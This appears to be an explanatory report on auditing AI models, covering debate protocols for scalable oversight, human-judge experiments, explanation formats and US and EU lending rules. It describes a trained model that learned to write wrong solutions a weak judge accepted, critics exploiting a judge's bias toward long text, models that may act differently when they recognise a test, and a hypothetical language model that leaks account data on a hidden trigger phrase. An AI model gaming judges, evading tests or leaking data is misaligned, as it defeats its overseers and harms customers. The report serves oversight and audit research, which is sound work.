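*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out the full argument, down to steps a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with not much more computing power than the argument requires. The researchers also wrote a Lean version of one of the paper's theorems.

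The disadvantage is the length of the argument. If an AI system submits a large change to a program, it must explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If each claim splits into q smaller claims over d levels, the debaters need time proportional to q^d. For many problems they could never finish writing the argument, even though the human may have to make only one judgement.

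#### Asking for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she scores more points the further off Bob was. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

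Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the error among ten more claims in the next round, his error falls to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from hiding an error that she can't find herself.

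But this also makes things harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every claim. Suppose her conclusion needs all ten claims to be true, and they are. If Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false, his estimates could imply that the conclusion is certainly false, because it might be that exactly one claim is false in every case. Yet each estimate is off by only ten points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to have a "stable" argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. In the example, ρ is 10. Stable arguments have a small ρ, so slight doubts about each claim can't overturn the conclusion.

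The protocol resists lies even when arguments are unstable. If Alice's argument is false and unstable, Bob can still win on average with not much more computation than Alice. But if her argument is true and unstable, she may also lose, because the protocol can't distinguish the two cases. An inspector who used it would sometimes reject a good model because its developer had only an unstable argument for it.

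The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about some of them. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims Alice makes at each step. When q is ten, this factor is about a billion. The researchers assume that q stays small.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability with conditional probabilities, the chances that a claim is true given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each claim separately. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later joined as authors.

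### How much does the conclusion depend on each piece of evidence?

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun also worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler method that gives a guarantee for every question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a claim that is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers, or 66, support the claim. A majority is at least 50, so if most papers don't support the claim, at most 49 do. At least 17 of Alice's 66 must then be false examples. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of catching a lie.

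Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single false example would make her wrong, so Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses. An honest Alice therefore has to find an argument that would still hold despite a few mistakes.

Li and colleagues measure this with "fractional block sensitivity", written ρ. Bob gives each smaller claim a weight, keeping the total as small as possible while ensuring that any set of claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. The total of all the weights is ρ. If Bob picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ whenever Alice's conclusion is false. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 4.

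| What decides the conclusion | What Alice says | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers support it | 66 do | About 4 |
| Most of 99 papers support it | 50 do | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | All are | 99 |
| An odd number of 99 inputs are true | Any combination | 99 |

The method can repeat this for several levels. Whether a paper is correct might depend on most of 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more. After three levels, there are 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. In each run of the debate, Bob follows a single path down, and a person judges the claim at the end. If Alice is lying and ρ is 4 at every level, each run catches her with a probability of at least 1/4³ = 1/64. To have a 99% chance of catching her at least once, the judge makes 293 judgements instead of nearly a million, because the number of judgements grows with ρ^d instead of q^d.

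The paper also proves that no method can do much better under the same assumptions. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements to be right with probability 1 − ε both when Alice's answers are all true and when false ones have changed the conclusion. In the example, a checker needs at least 52 judgements to be right 90% of the time in each case.

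This lower bound assumes that the checker can learn about human judgements only by asking for them. If it had a description of the process that produces them, it might need fewer judgements, as in classical results about proofs where the judge is an ordinary program. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can "read the code" of human judgement.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, shows that a single AI system can sometimes convince a checker without an opponent. This can work when the computation still gives the right answer even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. This again requires an argument that doesn't depend too much on any one piece of evidence.

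The postcode claim is as sensitive as possible, because just one pair of applications with different decisions, out of 524,288 pairs, makes it false. If Alice's argument lists the pairs, ρ is 524,288, and Bob's random choice is no better than ordinary random testing. Dividing the list into halves, quarters and so on doesn't help, because ρ is then 2 at each of 19 levels, and 2^19 is again 524,288.

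One false step can also invalidate a formal proof, but a proof checker can check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that a future system might require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. The postcode claim would go to the proof checker, and a claim that the model treats most customers reasonably could go to a debate.

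### Debate with real judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Every participant chose between two statements, read AI arguments about them, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the statements and answered the participant's questions.

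| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the last three rows are statistically significant. But the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so some of its improvement only brought it up to that level. It finished about nine percentage points above the consultancy group. The votes came from a later analysis that combined people's separate answers. When groups discussed the debate instead, their accuracy stayed almost the same, at about 62%.

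People's confidence helped predict whether their judgements were right. Only 28% of judgements were made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were right. A lender's inspector could accept these judgements and send the rest to an expert, although a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

Debate was less reliable at helping AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

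*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests a reason for such mixed results. In the study, weaker models judged whether stronger models had solved programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect on the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. This explanation is still tentative because the study covered only five pairs.

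Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. So for these tasks, an answer followed by one criticism worked as well as a longer debate and gave the judge less to read.

#### Debate during training

A model that trains against a judge can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers used the known answers instead of a judge.

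In early experiments, the critic could write as much as it liked. Its criticisms grew much longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards longer text. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also prevented the critic from giving details that might have helped. The researchers think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

### From a bit to a human judgement

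The theorems count every query as one unit of work, but some queries can take much more effort than others. Checking that "1 and 1" is 1 takes a second and leaves no room for opinion, while deciding whether a published paper is correct could take an expert a day. At that rate, the 293 judgements in the example with 99 papers would take more than a working year.

Human judgements can also be wrong, but Li and colleagues model them as always right. Under that assumption, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves that she lied. If judges are wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of winning all 293 runs. The inspector would then have to look at how often she loses, which would be 1% of runs if she is honest and about 2.5% if she is dishonest and hard to catch.

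In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were wrong 42% of the time after a debate. With judges that unreliable, the two rates would be 42% and 42.25%, and telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of judgements. The questions at the end of a well-designed debate should be easier than those in the experiment, but nobody has measured how much easier. More judgements also help only if the judges' errors are independent. If most judges share the same false belief, asking more of them will mostly repeat the same mistake.

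## Which format should an auditor ask for?

An auditor can choose a format by starting from the questions the explanation has to answer. Darwiche and Marquis likewise recommend that designers of reasoning software list the queries and transformations the application needs, then choose the most succinct language that supports all of them in polynomial time. A transformation turns one description into another. For example, fixing "has a salary" at yes turns the lender's policy into one for salaried applicants only.

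Suppose the lender's inspector wants to know whether certain answers on an application guarantee a refusal, and how many possible applications the model approves. The inspector can work out both quickly from either an OBDD or a d-DNNF. The procedure selects a d-DNNF because d-DNNFs are more succinct.

The choice changes if the inspector also asks whether postcode ever matters. Postcode never matters if and only if the policy with postcode fixed at yes is equivalent to the policy with it fixed at no. OBDDs have a fast equivalence test, but for d-DNNFs Darwiche and Marquis know only of a randomised one. The inspector therefore has a reason to switch from a d-DNNF to an OBDD, even though the OBDD is longer. The inspector can also answer all three questions quickly with a decision tree, so can ask for either the OBDD or the tree, whichever is smaller for this model.

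### What an audit adds

Darwiche and Marquis assume that a computer will answer the questions and that the description is exact. An auditor also has to consider who will check the explanation, how much error is acceptable, and whether the explanation's author might want to mislead. These additional considerations combine findings from earlier sections and are not part of Darwiche and Marquis's method.

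If software does the checking, the format can be unreadable to humans, and speed matters most. If a person does the checking, the explanation should introduce few new concepts and let them check one case at a time. Many audits need both kinds of checking, and therefore more than one format.

The acceptable error depends on the claim. An explanation that is right on average can describe a model's usual behaviour, but if a single exception would make the claim false, the explanation has to be exact. When a model returns a score, the auditor must also decide how large a change counts. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) treats two scores as the same if they differ by at most a chosen amount δ. If δ is 0.05, a reason for a score of 0.62 guarantees only that the score stays between 0.57 and 0.67. If a lender approves scores above 0.6, the decision could still change, so this δ is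 too large.

An author can mislead without writing anything false. Suppose the lender refuses tenants who have missed a payment, and also refuses tenants in certain postcodes. If an applicant meets both conditions, each is a sufficient reason for refusal, and the lender can report the missed payment without mentioning the postcode. The auditor should therefore choose the questions. The auditor also needs to confirm that the description matches the model the lender uses, either by comparing them on every input or by converting the model independently.

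### One refused applicant

Suppose the model approves anyone who has either a salary and a clean payment record or a guarantor and a deposit. It ignores the other 16 inputs. It refuses an applicant who has a salary but has missed a payment and has no guarantor or deposit. The table compares five ways to explain the refusal.

| Format | What the applicant would see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
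| Sufficient reason | Missed payment, no guarantor | A guarantor alone would not help |
| Smallest changes | A clean payment record, or a guarantor and a deposit together | How the model treats other applicants |
| SHAP scores | Payment record −0.35, guarantor −0.10, deposit −0.10, salary +0.11 | The guarantor and deposit help only together |
| List of factors | Payment record, guarantor, deposit | Which combinations would lead to approval |
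| Whole policy | Both approval rules | Nothing here, but a real policy may be too long to read |

Marques-Silva calls a minimal sufficient reason an "abductive explanation". A "contrastive explanation" is a minimal set of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed. An applicant who read only the sufficient reason might find a guarantor, reapply and be refused again, because a missed payment and no deposit are also enough.

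SHAP is one of the most widely used methods for giving each input a score. It reveals the applicant's answers one at a time and records how much each changes the average output over the answers still hidden. It then averages each answer's changes over every possible order. The scores in the table use 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and treat all applications as equally likely. The guarantor and the deposit change the decision only together, but each scores −0.10, which suggests that either would help a little on its own.

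The smallest changes are also the easiest to check. An auditor can establish in three runs of the model that the applicant needs both a guarantor and a deposit: one with both, one with only the guarantor and one with only the deposit. Confirming the sufficient reason takes 262,144 runs without a shortcut.

For this audit, the best choice is a list of the smallest changes the applicant could realistically make. Software can confirm that the changes would work, and the applicant can check whether the recorded facts, such as a missed payment, are true.

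### What the law requires in a notice

The EU Court of Justice took a similar view in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). It ruled out a complex formula as an explanation and suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a contrastive explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority may therefore receive a much fuller account than the customer.

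Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, significantly affects them. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The explanation must be clear and meaningful and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article sets no length or format. It is meant for the person affected, and an explanation of one decision gives an auditor little evidence about the model as a whole.

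US rules are more specific about length. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes an official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The comment sets no fixed number, but the bureau advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. This advice was still in place in August 2026.

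The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. There are 6,195 ways to choose one to four factors from 20, so a notice that only names factors carries at most about 12.6 bits.

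Two notices can follow the commentary and still give different main reasons for the same refusal. For a credit-scoring system, the commentary lets the lender cite the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The lender can use the average for all applicants or only for those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
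|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 30 | 22 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 30 |

In this example, the applicant's largest shortfall is in payment record by the first method and in length of residence by the second. An auditor who compares notices from different lenders therefore needs to know which method each lender used.

The CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on notices, but the commentary still requires accuracy. A circular from the CFPB (2023) told lenders using AI or complex credit models not to rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms.

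### Does a protected attribute ever change the outcome?

Now suppose the lender claims that an applicant's sex never changes the outcome. This is a global claim, and even a large collection of accurate refusal notices can't establish it.

A hypothetical applicant misses the pass mark by one point. Compared with applicants who just passed, she lost 6 points on payment record, 5 on income, 4 on debts, 3 on length of residence and 2 for being a woman. A high score for savings made up most of the difference. A notice that lists only her four largest shortfalls doesn't mention sex, although she would have passed without that 2-point penalty. The notices also leave out everyone the model approved, so an auditor can't use them to check whether some men passed only because of their sex.

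| Format | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal notices | The main factors in each refusal | Small factors that decide close cases, and all approvals |
| Short rules that match 99.9% of decisions | The usual pattern | Exceptions that depend on sex |
| Exact rule set | Whether any rule mentions sex | Whether a rule that mentions sex affects anyone, unless software can work it out |
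| Reduced OBDD | Whether sex can change any decision | Other inputs that stand in for sex |
| Approval rates by sex | Unequal outcomes among real applicants | What caused them |

With 20 inputs, a computer can compare every pair of applications that differ only in sex, just as it can for postcode. With many more inputs, a reduced OBDD is the better choice if software can build one of manageable size. Reduction merges identical parts of the diagram and removes any test whose two branches lead to the same place. A reduced OBDD contains a test of sex if and only if sex changes the decision for at least one possible application, so the inspector only needs to search the diagram for that test. If the lender supplies the diagram, the inspector must first confirm that it matches the model.

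If software can't build the diagram, the lender can remove sex from the model's inputs, which guarantees the claim. Other inputs may still stand in for sex, as with postcode, so the inspector also needs approval rates by sex. Those rates depend on who applies as well as on the model, so a description of the model alone can't supply them.

The US lending rule Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy with discriminatory effects, such as unequal approval rates, and no legitimate business justification, even without intent to discriminate. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule issued on April 22, 2026 removed this test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise this kind of liability. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* gives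 July 21, 2026 as the date the amended commentary took effect.

The CFPB says the amendments clarify the obligations in the Act. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees, arguing in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change goes against 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The National Urban League and another organisation challenged the changes in federal court on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

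For this audit, the inspector should ask for an exact check of the claim about sex and, separately, for approval rates by sex. Under the new rule, unequal rates alone don't make a lender liable under Regulation B, but the rates are the only evidence in the table about outcomes for real applicants.

### One record with several short views

The applicant and the inspector need different explanations, but software can produce both from the same exact record. That record could be an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) that the inspector's software has compared with the model. Nobody has to read the whole diagram. The applicant is told "a guarantor and a deposit together would lead to approval", and the inspector is told "the diagram contains no test of the applicant's sex". Anyone with access to the record can recompute either statement. Like a proof, the record covers only one version of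 the model.

A query language lets the auditor decide which views to produce. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, describe a query language called ExplAIner for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Its queries refer to partial applications, in which each field contains yes, no or a blank. The language has four basic relations:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y ⊆ x | Every answer filled in on y is the same on x |
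| y ≼ x | y has at most as many answers filled in as x |
| AllPos(y) | The model approves every way of filling in y's blanks |
| AllNeg(y) | The model refuses every way of filling in y's blanks |

If x is a complete application, then y is a sufficient reason for the decision on x when

y ⊆ x and (AllPos(x) → AllPos(y)) and (AllNeg(x) → AllNeg(y))

In words, y is a set of the applicant's answers that guarantees the same decision. The auditor can also require that no sufficient reason has fewer answers, or ask whether a particular answer appears in at least one minimal reason. With the second query, the auditor would catch the lender that reported missed payments but left out postcode, because postcode appears in the other minimal reason.

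The claim about sex can also be expressed in the language. It is false if there is a partial application z in which only sex is blank and neither AllPos(z) nor AllNeg(z) is true. One way of filling in the blank then leads to approval and the other to refusal.

#### Why the language has restrictions

ExplAIner extends an earlier language called FOIL. Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL query can identify the shortest sufficient reason, even for decision trees. Suppose the lender approves anyone who meets every condition in group A or every condition in group B. An applicant who meets them all has two minimal reasons, one for each group. To decide whether B's reason is one of the shortest, a query must compare the groups' sizes. Any fixed FOIL query fails to distinguish groups of equal size from groups whose sizes differ by one condition, once the groups are large enough. ExplAIner can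 compare them using the relation ≼.

FOIL is also too permissive in letting queries alternate "for every" and "there exists" without limit. Some of these queries are extremely hard to answer even when the model is a decision tree. ExplAIner restricts this alternation. Within a "there exists" query, "for every" can range only over partial applications with a single answer filled in. With 20 inputs, there are only 40 of these.

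This restriction lets a computer answer queries with a SAT solver, a program that searches for variable values that make a logical formula true. If AllPos and AllNeg are fast to evaluate, as they are for decision trees and d-DNNFs, the computer can answer any fixed ExplAIner query with a fixed number of solver calls, however large the model is. Each call can still take exponential time in the worst case. Marques-Silva argues that worst-case results are often a poor guide to practical difficulty and that SAT solvers have improved remarkably over the past two decades.

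These guarantees cover checking a proposed answer, such as whether a given reason is one of the shortest, but not finding one. For finding answers, Arenas and colleagues define a more limited language, Opt-FOIL, in which the number of solver calls needed grows polynomially with the size of the model and the application.

For a list of approval rules, AllNeg is fast but AllPos is not, so the guarantee covers only queries that don't use AllPos. A neural network generally has to be converted to a suitable format first, and the result may be too large to use. ExplAIner also has no query that returns the number of approved applications, but an inspector can count them directly on the OBDD.

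### A language model that may leak data

Suppose the lender also uses a language model to answer customers' emails. A former employee says that the model occasionally sends a customer's account details to an outside address when an email contains a certain phrase, but the employee doesn't know the phrase. The auditor wants to know whether this ever happens.

The selection procedure can't find a suitable format here, because nobody can produce an exact description of a large language model that lets the auditor answer this question quickly. The auditor has to treat the two possible answers differently. If the model leaks data, a single example proves it. The developer or auditor can record the email, the model version and the settings, including the random seed, and anyone with access can rerun the example. No comparably short record would prove that the model never leaks data.

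| Format | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible example | The model can leak data | How often it happens |
| Tests on a million ordinary emails | The approximate rate in ordinary use | A phrase that customers almost never write |
| The model's written reasoning | A stated plan to send the details | Reasoning that the model doesn't write out |
| Attribution graph | Some of the steps behind one leak | Other ways the model could leak data |
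| English descriptions of activations | Possible signs of a hidden plan | Leaks at positions nobody examined, and some descriptions are false |
| Debate | A leak that the opposing system can find | A leak that neither system can find |

If a million randomly chosen emails produce no leaks, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a million, because at that rate the chance of seeing no leaks would be e^(−3), or about 5%. But a model that answers 10 million emails a year could still leak almost 30 times a year. The test also doesn't measure the risk from someone who knows the phrase and uses it deliberately.

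The developer may want the model to pass, so the auditor should choose the test emails and run them independently. The tests should closely resemble normal use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

For this audit, the auditor should ask for reproducible examples of any known leaks and enough access to search for more. Attribution graphs and English descriptions are useful for investigating suspicious responses, especially if the auditor can change the model's activity and see whether the leak stops. None of these formats would show that the model never leaks data.

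If the lender needs a guarantee, it can put a short conventional program between the model and the email system. The program could send each reply only to the registered address of the customer who wrote in, whatever address the model chose. A person could read the program, and a proof checker could verify that no reply goes anywhere else, provided the model has no other way to send data. The guarantee would not cover what the replies contain, so the model could still include one customer's account details in a reply to another.
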